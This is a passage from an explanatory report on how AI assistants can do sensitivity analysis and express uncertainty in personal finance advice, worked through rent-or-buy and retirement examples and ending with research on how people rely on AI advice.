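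Suppose a year-by-year calculation has the rent, the house price, property tax and maintenance all rising 3% a year. She pays 3% of the price in fees to buy and 6% to sell, and the loan is assumed to be interest-only to keep the arithmetic simple. If she rents, she keeps the deposit and the buying fees in savings at 5%, and adds whatever she saves by not owning. After seven years she has about $142,800 if she rents and $142,400 if she buys. If rents rise 4% a year instead, she ends up about $6,300 better off buying, and if they rise 2%, about $7,000 better off renting. Rent growth is therefore a decisive assumption, but the assistant could not have found it by varying the inputs of the simplified formula, because rent growth isn't one of them.

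Several other things are missing:

- *Insurance and tax relief.* Bourassa and Haurin, who outline a housing affordability index based on user cost, include property insurance and the income tax deductions for mortgage interest and property tax.
- *Monthly cash.* On a 30-year loan she would pay about $2,760 a month for the mortgage, tax and maintenance, compared with $2,200 in rent. Part of that repays the loan, so it isn't a cost in the formula, but she still has to find the money.
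- *Access to the gain.* As the blog post *The limits of knowledge in economics* (2014) points out, a $5,000 rise in a home's value is worth less than a cheque for $5,000, because the owner still has to live somewhere and the neighbours' houses have gone up as well.
- *Risk.* An owner has most of her wealth in one building on one street.
- *Preferences.* A garden, or freedom from landlords, could easily be worth more to her than $340 a year.

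### Telling the user

"Based on your numbers, you should rent" would be a bad answer because, although it follows correctly from the starting values, it leaves out that renting and buying are nearly tied.

A better one takes three sentences: "Renting and buying cost almost the same if you stay seven years and house prices rise 3% a year. Nobody knows what prices will do, and renting would be about $8,000 a year cheaper if they rose 1% a year, while buying would be cheaper by about the same amount if they rose 5%. I'd lean towards renting if you'll stay less than about five years, so how long do you expect to stay?"

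The better answer leaves out the $340, which is far smaller than the uncertainty around it. If she replies that her children have just started school and she will stay at least ten years, buying comes out ahead by about $1,200 a year under the starting values. She can also see that house prices matter more than how long she stays, which a bare recommendation to rent would not have shown her.

### Inputs that move together

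The ranking table changes one input and holds the rest fixed, but in real economies the rest rarely stay fixed. A joint analysis can start with two inputs, as in this table, which varies price growth and length of stay together and shows which option is cheaper and by how much a year.

| | Stays 3 years | Stays 7 years | Stays 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices rise 1% a year | Renting, $15,200 | Renting, $8,300 | Renting, $6,200 |
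| Prices rise 3% a year | Renting, $7,200 | Renting, $340 | Buying, $1,800 |
| Prices rise 5% a year | Buying, $800 | Buying, $7,700 | Buying, $9,800 |

Her length of stay can change the recommendation only if home prices grow between about 2.5% and 4.8% a year. Below that range, renting is better for any stay of up to 12 years, and above it, buying is better for any stay of at least three years. The one-way table showed a break-even stay of 7.5 years but didn't show that this figure depends on a forecast of price growth.

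Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, explain that a two-way table captures the interaction between two inputs, but the number of pairs grows quickly as inputs are added. Seven inputs make 21 pairs, and few users will read 21 tables.

Some inputs also share a cause. Mortgage rates generally follow the yield on ten-year government bonds, which also affects what her savings can earn. If the mortgage rate and the return on her savings both rise by one percentage point, owning costs $4,000 a year more, compared with $3,200 if only the mortgage rate rises. High mortgage rates can also hold back house prices. In July, Realtor.com cut its forecast for 2026 prices as mortgage rates stayed high (Once, 2026, *Home price growth to fall behind inflation, Realtor.com forecast shows*). According to Himmelberg and colleagues, prices should in theory respond more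 strongly to interest rates when rates are already low, and more strongly still in cities with fast long-run growth. An assistant therefore can't rely on a fixed relationship between rates and prices carried over from last year.

Scenarios handle shared causes better, because each one is a consistent story about the economy:

| Scenario | Mortgage rate | Return on savings | Price growth | Cheaper option |
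|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates stay high and the market stalls | 7.2% | 5% | 1% | Renting, by $10,600 a year |
| Rates ease and buyers return | 6% | 4% | 4% | Buying, by $6,100 a year |
| Inflation lifts everything | 7.4% | 6% | 5% | Buying, by $4,000 a year |

The first and third scenarios have similar mortgage rates but opposite answers, so "wait until rates fall" would be poor advice on its own. Kozlova and Yeomans note that a scenario changes several inputs at once and so doesn't show which one changed the answer. An assistant should therefore use scenarios alongside the one-way ranking. Two or three scenarios are probably enough.

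### Thresholds in tax and benefit rules

One-way analysis also fails where a rule has a threshold. American taxpayers can deduct mortgage interest and property tax from taxable income only if they give up the standard deduction. This is a fixed amount, which in 2026 is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple filing together. In the example, interest and property tax total about $25,600 in the first year.

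If the woman is single and has no other deductions, her $25,600 exceeds the standard deduction by $9,500. At a 22% tax rate, she saves about $2,100, which makes buying roughly $1,700 cheaper than renting. If she is married, $25,600 is below the standard deduction and she saves nothing. Her marital status would change the recommendation, and an assistant that relied on the formula would not ask about it.

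When a threshold is involved, testing assumptions one at a time can also miss interactions. Suppose she is married and the couple pay $5,000 in state income tax, which is deductible too. Their deductions rise to $30,600, still below the threshold. If the mortgage rate is 7.4% but they pay no state income tax, the total is about $28,500, which is below it as well. An assistant testing each change separately would conclude that neither affects their federal tax. With both changes, the total is about $33,500, which is above the threshold, so their federal tax falls.

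The saving in that case is only about $280. Other thresholds cost more to cross, and some are cliffs, where one extra dollar of income triggers a new charge. Medicare premiums work this way for retirees with higher incomes. A retiree who takes a large withdrawal to pay for a new roof may owe higher premiums two years later, and an assistant that tested her spending only at evenly spaced amounts could miss the increase. The assistant should look up the thresholds near a user's financial position and test values on both sides of each.

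### Varying everything at once

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once, usually with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then measures how much of the variation in the answers comes from each input.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show how much an analyst misses by changing one input at a time. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. An analyst who starts from the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. The points tested all lie within a sphere that fits inside the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills a quarter of one percent of the space, and with the seven in the rent-or-buy table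 it fills about 4%. The corners include the cases where several things go wrong together, such as a short stay in a falling market with a leaking roof.

Analysts have been slow to adopt these methods. About a third of the highly cited papers that Saltelli and colleagues reviewed changed one input at a time. Kozlova and Yeomans found that 66% of 131 papers on investment decisions did the same, and only four used a global method.

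For the rent-or-buy case, the global method mostly confirms the simpler one. If every value in each range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, price growth accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the cost of owning, length of stay for about 15%, maintenance for a little under 10% and the mortgage rate for about 5%. The order is the same as in the one-way table because the formula is nearly linear, and Saltelli and colleagues accept that one-way analysis is adequate for linear models. Length of stay is the exception to this linearity, since staying a fourth year lowers the yearly cost by $3,000, while staying a twelfth lowers it by less than $300.

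Monte Carlo filtering, a related technique, suits advice particularly well. The computer sorts the simulated cases into those where renting is better and those where buying is better, then compares the inputs in the two groups. An input that looks the same in both groups doesn't affect the recommendation, even if it changes the cost. Kozlova and Yeomans recommend the method for outcomes that depend on crossing a threshold, as a choice between two options does.

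An assistant can simulate thousands of cases in under a second, so it has little reason to skip this step when the rules contain thresholds or the inputs interact. The user needs to see only the results. Using the simulated cases to state a probability raises separate problems, because the share of cases in which renting is the better choice depends on the ranges the assistant chose.

### Why the sums should run in code

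A language model may make mistakes when it works through a calculation in prose. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial calculations with known answers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 29% of 100 right, and GPT-5, released in 2025, got 98% of 50 right. Calculations run in the programming language Python were all correct. *QuantEval* (2026) reports that models often choose the right formula and then make mistakes in arithmetic or units. In *CIFQA* (2026), the main errors included choosing the wrong interest rate and accumulating rounding errors over several steps.

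Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, so accuracy is becoming a weaker reason for using code. A better one is that other people can inspect and rerun it. The rent-or-buy formula takes a few lines of Python:

```python
def owning_cost(price=400_000, loan_share=0.80, mortgage_rate=0.065,
                savings_return=0.05, property_tax=0.012,
                maintenance=0.01, price_growth=0.03,
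                buy_sell_costs=0.09, years=7):
    rate = (loan_share * mortgage_rate
            + (1 - loan_share) * savings_return
            + property_tax + maintenance - price_growth)
    return price * rate + price * buy_sell_costs / years

rent = 26_400
owning_cost() - rent                      # 343: renting is cheaper
owning_cost(price_growth=0.04) - rent     # -3657: buying is cheaper
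```

The function lists each assumption's name and value in one place. If the woman replies that her lender has offered 7.2%, the assistant changes that number and reruns the function, and every other assumption stays the same. If the model did the calculation in prose, it might change the maintenance figure on the second attempt, and neither of them would notice. The same function produces the ranking table, the break-even values and the scenarios. She or an adviser can also read the list of inputs and see that rent growth is missing.

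If the assistant pastes results into a spreadsheet instead of formulas, the user can't change an assumption and see the effect. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on building financial spreadsheets. ChatGPT and Claude, working inside Excel, often typed numbers into cells where formulas should have been. Those numbers were usually correct, but the best agent scored 92 out of 100 on easy tasks and 73 on medium-hard ones, so a long calculation still needs checking.

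Showing the calculation also helps guard against irrelevant influences. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports that opinions a model has read in passing can steer its decisions, and its test tasks include a choice between buying and renting. Doing the calculation in code doesn't remove this influence, since the model still picks the inputs, but a user can dispute an assumed price growth of 5% more easily than a general enthusiasm for owning.

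### What code does not fix

A program can run without errors even when its formula is wrong. If the assistant forgets that the deposit could have earned interest, the result favors buying by about $3,700 a year. Professionals make such mistakes too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a tax test for AI models and found that the test's reference program had left out a rule that stops one line of the form from going below zero. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 official answers.

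Mismatched inputs are just as easy to miss. Realtor.com expects inflation of 2.9% in 2027, according to a December 2026 article in EconoTimes, so its forecast of 1.2% home-price growth is a fall of about 1.7% after inflation. The formula needs the 1.2% figure because it uses a mortgage rate that includes inflation. An assistant that entered −1.7% would overstate the cost of owning by $11,600 a year, and the program would give no error message.

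The ranges can be wrong as well. In the same forecast, prices fall in 11 of the 100 largest metropolitan areas, and by 5.2% in Austin, Texas. A national range of 1% to 5% would mislead a buyer in Austin, at least for the first year. Local differences were also wide in the year to the third quarter of 2025, when prices rose 6.9% in Illinois and fell 10.8% around Cape Coral, Florida, according to MortgagePoint (2025). Saltelli and colleagues warn that analysts may also adjust their ranges until the result looks acceptable. An assistant could make almost any recommendation look robust by testing price growth only from 2.8% to 3%, so each range needs a source beside it.

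Automatic checks can miss errors in the information behind an answer. Rajpurohit and colleagues used a program to check that every number in an answer matched the calculation behind it. Two answers passed even though they presented one chipmaker's figures as those of Nvidia and Alphabet. In another experiment, the researchers corrupted one figure in the evidence. Checking answers against that same evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking them against the original document caught 77%. An assistant advising a home buyer should therefore check the mortgage rate against the lender's letter, since its own notes may contain the mistake.

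Global analysis catches some of these errors. Saltelli and colleagues say that running one usually reveals a fault in the model, because extreme combinations of inputs produce obviously absurd results. If a simulation shows someone profiting from buying a house and selling it a year later in a flat market, the formula probably omits selling costs.

### Break-even values as triggers for agents

An agent that keeps working after the conversation ends can use break-even values to decide when to return to the user. Suppose the woman decides to keep renting and asks the agent to watch the market. It saves the recommendation, the inputs and their break-even values, and sets up these triggers:

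| Input | Renting stays cheaper while | How the agent finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage rate | It is above 6.4% | Freddie Mac's weekly average, or a lender's quote |
| Rent | It is below about $2,230 a month | Her renewal letter or bank payments |
| Price of the house | It is above about $395,000 | The listing |
| Length of stay | She plans to leave within 7.5 years | It asks her |
| Price growth | It averages less than 3.1% | It can't, so it reviews the forecasts on a set date |

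The agent can't fully monitor the assumptions in the last two rows. Price growth over the next seven years matters most, but nobody can observe it in advance, and a new job in another city won't appear in any market feed. The agent should therefore also check in with her on fixed dates, such as two months before her lease ends.

A trigger set at the break-even value goes off when the options are equally good, so the alert gives her little reason to move. If she would move only to save at least $1,000 a year, the mortgage trigger should be about 6.1%. Rates also fluctuate from week to week, so after one alert the agent could wait to send another until the rate has risen above 6.4% and fallen back to the trigger.

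Each trigger depends on the other inputs. If the agent lowers its estimate of price growth to 1.2%, the break-even mortgage rate drops from 6.4% to about 4.1%. If it kept the old trigger, it would tell her to buy at 6%, when renting was still far cheaper. The agent has to recalculate every trigger whenever an input changes, which is another reason to keep the formula in code.

The agent also has to use the rate for the right loan term. In the week when the 30-year average was 7.21%, the 15-year average was 6.5%, and an agent that confused them would wrongly treat rates as close to the trigger. The system built by Rajpurohit and colleagues stores each item with its source and a freshness label, and live share prices expire after 60 seconds. A mortgage agent could similarly store each rate with its loan term, its date and, for a lender's quote, the day it expires.

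Crossing a trigger should end an agent's permission to act as well as alert the user. Suppose she lets the agent lock in a mortgage rate below 6.1% on a particular house. That permission depends on her rent, the agreed price and her plan to stay seven years. With a 6.1% mortgage, buying stays cheaper than renting only while maintenance costs less than about 1.2% of the price a year. If the inspection finds that the roof needs replacing, maintenance may cost more than that, and the agent should stop and ask her even if the rate has fallen below 6.1%. Before locking the rate, it should also check that she still plans to stay seven years.

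## Giving ranges and probabilities without false precision

An AI assistant should show a 62-year-old how far she can rely on its figures before it tells her she can afford to retire. If she resigns, she may not get her job back, whereas an agent that watches mortgage rates can correct its advice every week. The disclaimer "These are estimates and actual results may vary" doesn't show her how reliable the figures are, because it lumps together three uncertainties that call for different responses.

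### Three uncertainties

| Uncertainty | In the retirement case | What reduces it | How to express it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in the world | Future returns, how long she lives | Nothing, until it happens | A range or a probability |
| Doubt about the model and its inputs | Whether to expect 2% or 4% a year, whether the formula includes tax | Comparing methods and forecasts | The answer under each plausible assumption |
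| Doubt about the assistant's facts | Her Social Security at 62, this year's tax thresholds | Looking them up, or asking her | A source and a date, or "I haven't checked this" |

The luck of when someone retires can more than double what they can spend. Morningstar's *The State of Retirement Income* (2025) examined 30-year retirements that began between 1927 and mid-1995, for people with half their money in shares and half in bonds. Someone who retired in late 1968 could withdraw 3.9% of the starting sum each year, adjusted for inflation, while someone who retired in mid-1982 could withdraw 10.5%. On savings of $600,000, that is $23,400 or $63,000 a year, and an adviser in 1968 could not have known which amount a new retiree would be able to withdraw.

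Doubt about the model is smaller here but harder to see. When Morningstar changed how it forecasts returns in 2025, its new method put the safe starting withdrawal for an even mix of shares and bonds at 3.9%, while the old one would have put it at 3.6%. The difference is $1,800 a year on $600,000. The inputs also change. Arnott (2026) reports in *Why Starting Safe Withdrawal Rates Are Looking Better for 2027 Retirees* that Morningstar's 30-year forecast for American bonds rose from 4.64% a year to 5.49% in twelve months. Nobody has a record of how often such 30-year forecasts come true, so an assistant can't honestly attach a probability to one, but it can show her the answer under two or three of them.

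An assistant also shouldn't give probabilities for facts it could check. The age at which American retirees must start withdrawing from most retirement accounts has risen from 70½ to 72 and then to 73, and it will rise to 75 in 2033. All four ages appear online, usually without a date, according to Kiplinger's *How to Fact-Check AI Financial Advice in 7 Steps*. Missing a $40,000 withdrawal can lead to a $10,000 penalty. "You will probably have to start at 73" makes a legal requirement sound like a prediction. Kiplinger's advice to put a year and an agency beside every figure is sound, although its claim that chatbots don't look anything up is too broad, since many can now search the web.

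An assistant should also avoid basing a range on its own confidence in an estimate. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate quantities such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and to give ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. The ranges contained it about 65% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, the share was nearly the same whether the researchers asked for 90%, 95% or 99%. They tested only small, older models, and newer ones may do better. Still, the assistant should calculate its ranges where it can.

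### What $600,000 can pay

The simplest calculation assumes that her savings earn the same return every year and reach zero at the end. If *S* is her savings, *r* the yearly return after inflation and *n* the number of years, she can withdraw

*W* = *S*·*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

at the end of each year. If *r* is zero, she divides her savings by the number of years. The table gives the results in today's money, before tax.

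| Return after inflation | 25 years, to age 87 | 30 years, to age 92 | 35 years, to age 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $17,100 |
| 2% | $30,700 | $26,800 | $24,000 |
| 4% | $38,400 | $34,700 | $32,100 |

She plans to withdraw $28,000 a year, which works in four of the nine cells. The cells are not equally likely, so that doesn't give her a four-in-nine chance.

For 30 years at 2%, the exact result is $26,790, but telling her "You can spend $26,790 a year" would mislead her. If the return is 2.1%, the figure rises by about $370, and if she lives one year longer, it falls by about $630. To get the figure right to within $10, she would need to know her average return over the three decades to within 0.003 percentage points. The statement also leaves out the $20,000 a year she would have to live on if her savings only kept pace with prices.

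As a rule of thumb, the assistant can round to about a tenth of the width of the range. Returns from 0% to 4% over 30 years give a range about $15,000 wide, so the assistant can round to the nearest $1,000 and say "about $27,000 a year, but it could be anywhere from $20,000 to $35,000". If she will treat the figure as a spending limit, the assistant should round down to $26,000. The code should keep every digit until the last step, because rounding the return or the monthly amount early can change the result by more than the final rounding does.

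Legal limits should not be rounded. According to Kiplinger, a single retiree starts paying extra Medicare premiums once her income passes $109,000 in 2026. An assistant that rounds this to "about $110,000" could lead her to exceed the limit and owe the extra premiums.

### How a Monte Carlo simulation works

Real returns vary from year to year, and the formula ignores that. Most retirement software for professionals deals with it through Monte Carlo simulation. For the woman's savings and a withdrawal of $24,000 a year, it works like this:

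1. Choose an average return after inflation and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around the average. Suppose they are 4% and 10 percentage points, so that about two years in three return between −6% and 14%.
2. Draw a random return for the first year, apply it to $600,000 and subtract $24,000.
3. Do the same for each following year, until 30 years have passed or the money has run out.
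4. Record whether any money is left.
5. Simulate 1,000 such retirements and count the successes.

With these inputs, $24,000 a year lasts 30 years in about 850 of the 1,000 simulated retirements, and the software reports an "85% chance of success". That percentage is her own chance only if the two numbers used to generate the simulations are right, so it reflects the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

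Changing the average return by one point shows how much it conceals.

| Yearly withdrawal | Average return 3% | Average return 4% | Average return 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 90% | 95% | Over 95% |
| $24,000 | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| $28,000 | 50% | 70% | 85% |

All three returns are plausible, yet the middle row ranges from 70% to 95% across them. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dangers of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2023) warns that seemingly small changes like these can turn a comfortable projection into a ruinous one. The table rounds to the nearest five points because a second run of 1,000 trials could easily turn 85% into 83% or 87%. An assistant can remove that noise by running a million trials, but they would all use the same guess about returns.

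The simulation also shows a flaw in the formula. At a 4% return, the formula gave $34,700 a year, but if she withdrew that much in the simulation, she would run out of money in about six futures out of ten. Fluctuating returns that average 4% compound at only about 3.5%, because recovering from a 10% loss takes a gain of more than 10%. Morningstar's forecasts are simple averages of this sort, so an assistant that put one straight into the formula would overstate what she could spend by about $2,000 a year in this case. If she withdrew the corrected amount, she would still run out of money about half the time.

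Morningstar uses its own simulations to find the highest withdrawal that succeeds in at least 900 of 1,000 trials. The next table applies its 2025 results to $600,000.

| What Morningstar assumed | Starting rate | First year's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years of steady spending after inflation | 3.9% | $23,400 |
| The same, with 1% a year in fees and 60% in shares | 3.4% | $20,400 |
| 35 years instead of 30 | 3.5% | $21,000 |
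| Double spending in the last two years, to pay for care | 3.5% | $21,000 |
| Returns like those since 1926, with half in shares | 4.4% | $26,400 |
| Spending that changes with age as real retirees' does | 5.0% | $30,000 |
| Withdrawals that rise and fall with the market | up to 5.7% | $34,200 |

The first rate is now 4.1%, or $24,600, mainly because bond yields have risen, as Arnott explains. None of these figures allows for tax. For a woman retiring at 62, the figure in the 35-year row may be the fairest starting point, and it is $7,000 a year below her plan. The rates in the last two rows would support $28,000 a year, but only if she is willing and able to spend less at some point.

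### What a success rate hides

A success rate counts all failures equally. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, notes that the measure treats a retiree who runs out of money in the 10th year the same as one who runs out in the 30th, and a shortfall of $1 the same as one of $1 million. ThinkAdvisor's *Monte Carlo Failures Aren't Plane Crashes* (2023) gives the example of a plan that covers 34 years of spending and falls $1 short in the 35th, which also counts as a failure.

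In the simulation with withdrawals of $24,000 a year and a 4% return, the money runs out in about 15 futures out of 100. In six of those it runs out before she is 87, and in the other nine between 87 and 92, when she may no longer be alive. If she is, her income would fall from $46,000 a year to the $22,000 she gets from Social Security, a serious loss but not destitution. If Social Security covered 90% of her spending, the same chance of running out would be a far smaller problem.

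Successful trials vary just as much. Morningstar counts a trial as a success if even a penny remains, but it notes that the balance left in the middle trial is often quite high. A retiree who insists on 95% certainty will probably die with a lot of unspent money that she might have preferred to spend on travel.

The biggest omission in a standard simulation is that people adjust their spending. It has her withdraw the same amount every year while her savings collapse, which few people would do. Morningstar cites research by Derek Tharp, who concluded that retirees could reasonably start with a success rate as low as 50% if they were prepared to cut spending when markets were weak. But the cuts may be large. One method Morningstar tested withdraws a fixed percentage of the remaining savings each year. At 5.7%, a 20% fall in the woman's savings would reduce her withdrawal from about $34,000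 to $27,000. An assistant can't tell whether she could live with that, so it should ask how much of her $50,000 she could give up in a bad year before it quotes a success rate.

### Why the order of returns matters

The order of good and bad years doesn't change how much someone ends up with if she leaves her savings alone, but it does if she is withdrawing money, because what she takes out after a bad start can't grow when the market recovers. This table uses the woman's original plan of $28,000 a year.

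| Return after inflation | Savings left at 77 | Money lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for 15 years, then 4% | $180,000 | 84 |
| 2% every year | $323,000 | 90 |
| 4% for 15 years, then 0% | $520,000 | 95 |

Without withdrawals, $600,000 would grow to nearly $1.1 million over 30 years in all three cases. When withdrawals are included, the order of returns makes a difference of 11 years.

Morningstar found the same pattern in its simulations of retirees who held only shares. In nearly 70% of the failed trials, the investments had lost value by the end of the fifth year. Retirees whose investments had gained by then had only about a 4% chance of running out of money later. Johnson's *David Blanchett* (2026), a podcast interview with the retirement researcher, adds that losses just before retirement can also be especially damaging.

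Because the early years are so informative, the assistant can give her a checkpoint as well as a forecast. On the 2% path she would have about $517,000 at 67, so the assistant might tell her to recalculate if she has less than $500,000 by then. In the first row of the table she would have $460,000. If she recalculated at 2% for the 25 years to 92, she would cut her withdrawals to about $23,500, and even with another ten years of zero returns, her money would last until 89 instead of 84.

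### Why calculators disagree

For decades, designers of retirement calculators have chosen default returns, lifespans and tax treatments. Researchers and journalists have repeatedly entered the same household's details into several calculators and got different answers.

The most recent tests date from 2024. *We Tried 7 Different Retirement Calculators. Here's How They Add Up*, from AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports monthly incomes from $3,470 to $3,880 for one test subject, a spread of 12%. That is fairly reassuring, but AARP had excluded calculators with various problems and gives the spread for only that person. Super Consumers Australia ran one scenario through 22 pension-fund calculators and found wide variation in the final balance, the income and the age at which the money ran out, according to SuperGuide. Some calculators produced an income that was unreasonable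 for the balance they had projected. Super Consumers Australia's *Can We Count on Them?* points out that most made no allowance for renters' higher spending needs.

Older comparisons found wider gaps. In 2016 the research firm Corporate Insight entered the same data into calculators from 12 financial institutions and got monthly incomes ranging from $3,772 to $6,013, according to PLANADVISER's *Retirement Income Calculators Differ Widely*. Financial Planning Today reported that British tools had projected pension pots ranging from about £115,000 to nearly £370,000 for a 42-year-old earning £29,360. British pension statements now use prescribed growth rates, which removes one cause of such gaps. Each test used a different person and different tools, so these figures can't establish whether calculators have converged.

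A few of the older studies are more useful because they traced the causes. Turner and Witte (2009), in *Retirement Planning Software and Post-Retirement Risks*, ran six imaginary households through 12 programs. In several cases one program found the household's savings adequate and another found them inadequate:

- For a divorced woman of 60, one program let the user set her life expectancy, while the other planned to age 95, eight years longer.
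- For a couple who had just retired, one program counted the value of their house and the other ignored it.
- For a widow of 58, one program had no place to enter income from sources such as an inheritance.
- For a couple in their fifties, one program accepted the 8% return in the case description and the other allowed no more than 7%.

The programs agreed much more closely about a couple aged 74, because differences in assumptions had fewer years to compound. Their default inflation rates ranged from 2.3% to 4.6%. Gokhale and Kotlikoff had earlier compared two programs on 24 households and got very different advice on saving or life insurance for every one. They traced much of the gap to how each program handled household make-up, limits on borrowing and survivors' benefits. Kotlikoff's company made one of the two programs, which is a reason for caution about which was better, but not about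 how much they differed.

Most of these tests can't show which calculator was right. Dorman, Mulholland and colleagues tried to get round this in 2016 by inventing a couple who, by the researchers' own calculation, had only a 53% chance of a successful retirement. LeCompte's *Adequacy of Publicly Available Retirement Planning Tools* reports that 25 of 36 public tools failed to warn the couple, and that the average tool used only 57% of the inputs the researchers thought important. NAPA, an association of American pension advisers, reported the researchers' conclusion that the tools were extremely misleading in most cases. The 53% also came from a model, but a tool that shows such a couple to be on track is probably wrong on any reasonable assumptions.

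Default lifespans are still an easy source of error. Money Management described an analysis of Australian calculators in which half the providers assumed that people would live to 90 or 92, and the rest used ages from 81 to 89. AARP's calculator uses a lifespan of 87 for women, while a Social Security tool from the fund manager T. Rowe Price starts from 95. At a 2% return, the same woman could withdraw $30,700 a year under the first assumption and about $25,000 under the second. She might never notice the setting that caused this difference of about $5,700 a year.

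A single chatbot can produce this whole spread if it picks new assumptions in each conversation. Kiplinger suggests asking the same question twice on different days, then changing one detail to see whether the answer moves in a sensible direction. It would be better for the assistant to save one set of assumptions, date it, and say when it changes, so that users don't have to run these checks. Fidelity's *Detailed Methodology* (2026) does this for the firm's retirement tool and lists four earlier versions from the previous six months. The British government's Money and Pensions Service states that its calculator assumes 2.5% inflation and a full State Pension, so a user with gaps in her contributions can see that the result is too high for her.

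### Wording the answer

A range should be labeled with what it covers. The $20,000 to $35,000 above came from trying returns between 0% and 4%, and has no probability attached. In the simulation with a 4% average return, the most she could have withdrawn from the same savings every year for 30 years was between about $22,000 and $45,000 in 80% of futures. Both ranges are correct, but a user who saw either one without its label could mistake it for the best and worst that can happen.

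Words such as "likely" need a number beside them, because one reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 95%. The assistant can write "likely (about 85%)" or "in about 17 out of 20 simulated futures". It should use these numbers only for the chance of events in the world. If it is 85% sure of a tax rule, it should check the rule rather than give a percentage.

The assistant should state the downside in money and time, so that a user can plan for it: "In about one future in ten, your savings run out before you are 89 and you live on $22,000 a year." If the assistant says only "There is a 15% risk of failure," she has to guess what failure means and may picture losing her home.

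If the recommendation is the same across the whole range, the assistant should give it plainly. Suppose the woman wanted to withdraw only $15,000 a year. Her savings would last 40 years even if they only kept pace with inflation, so the assistant should say "Yes, you can afford that" and perhaps add a sentence about keeping the money out of risky investments. If it hedged this answer as heavily as the harder one, she would learn to ignore its hedges.

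For her actual plan, a reply might read:

"I wouldn't retire at 62 on $28,000 a year from savings unless you could cut back in bad years. I'd plan on $24,000, which means spending about $46,000 a year in total instead of $50,000. If your investments earn an average of 4% a year above inflation, your savings are likely to last until you are 92 (about an 85% chance). If they earn 3%, the chance is about 70%. Even at 4%, there is roughly a 10% chance that the money runs out before you are 89 and you live on Social Security alone. I haven't allowed for tax, and I'm relying on your figure of $22,000 for Social Security, so I'd check that against your statement before you resign."

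The reply begins with what to do and separates the three uncertainties. The percentages describe chance, the two returns show uncertainty about the model, and the last sentence addresses uncertainty about the facts.

### Whether ranges leave people unable to decide

Some people will find a range frustrating, and reasonably so if it is the whole answer. A woman who asks whether she can retire and hears only that she can withdraw "somewhere between $20,000 and $35,000" still has to work out the answer herself. She needs to settle on one amount, so the assistant should recommend a figure and use the range to explain it.

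The closest experimental evidence is mildly encouraging. The randomised trial in *Are Retirement Planning Tools Substitutes or Complements to Financial Capability?* gave workers an online calculator that projected the retirement income they should aim for. One group also saw the gap between that goal and the income they were on course to receive, and could test how different contributions changed the gap. This group saved an average of $174 a year more, an increase of 2.3%, so the extra figures and options didn't stop people from acting, at least on average. But the effect was small, it was larger for people who already knew more about finance, and the trial didn't compare a range with a single figure.

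The assistant should choose a point in the range based on how easily she can change course. A woman who has already retired might reasonably start near the middle, because she can easily cut her spending if she misses her checkpoint at 67. Resigning is much harder to reverse, so the assistant should lean towards the low end when advising on that decision. If she still wants $28,000 a year, it can calculate how much longer she would need to work to withdraw that amount safely.

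## How people respond to confidence, caveats and explanations

A 62-year-old can read an honest range of estimates and a short list of assumptions and still quit her job on advice that doesn't fit her, which is called overreliance. The same caveats could also lead her to reject good advice and work years longer than she needed to, which is called underreliance. A caveat that reduces overreliance can easily increase underreliance.

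A disclosure is best judged by what people do after reading it. Many experiments instead measure how much people trust an answer, because that is easier to ask about, but trust and behaviour often diverge.

### How readily people follow AI advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, with a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them reported that they had followed its advice.

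In the control group, who talked to the chatbot about their hobbies, 59.5% also reported following its advice. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better estimate of what the personal conversations added than the earlier figure alone.

People weren't noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% of those who received advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes reported following it. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. An assistant with access to a user's bank accounts may gain influence in the same way, whether or not its advice is right.

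The topics did not include money, and nobody checked whether participants had done what they reported. The researchers found very little of the advice harmful.

### Style and labels in money advice

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested whether people judge money advice by its content or its style. For each of eight personal finance scenarios, they wrote advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Each of 285 American adults rated advice on four scenarios, with a correct source label, a false one or none.

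Participants preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine of ten measures. The gap was fairly small for both trust and willingness to follow the advice, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap appeared even without labels, and correct labels added little. Labeling the AI-style text as a planner's raised its ratings for overall quality and for fitting the situation by nearly half a standard deviation compared with no label.

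People rated the AI style about as highly as the planner's for acknowledging risk, yet they trusted it less. An assistant could probably win more trust by copying a planner's manner, but that would also make its bad advice more persuasive.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), by the same team, appears to reanalyse the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. Style, label and type of decision explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in participants' ratings of quality, trust and intended reliance. Adding participants' judgements of the message, its safety and its source raised this to between 69% and 83%. But each participant gave all these ratings for the same short text, so the ratings would tend to correlate anyway. Participants reported how much they intended to rely on the text but made no financial decisions.

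### When a chatbot promotes the worse fund

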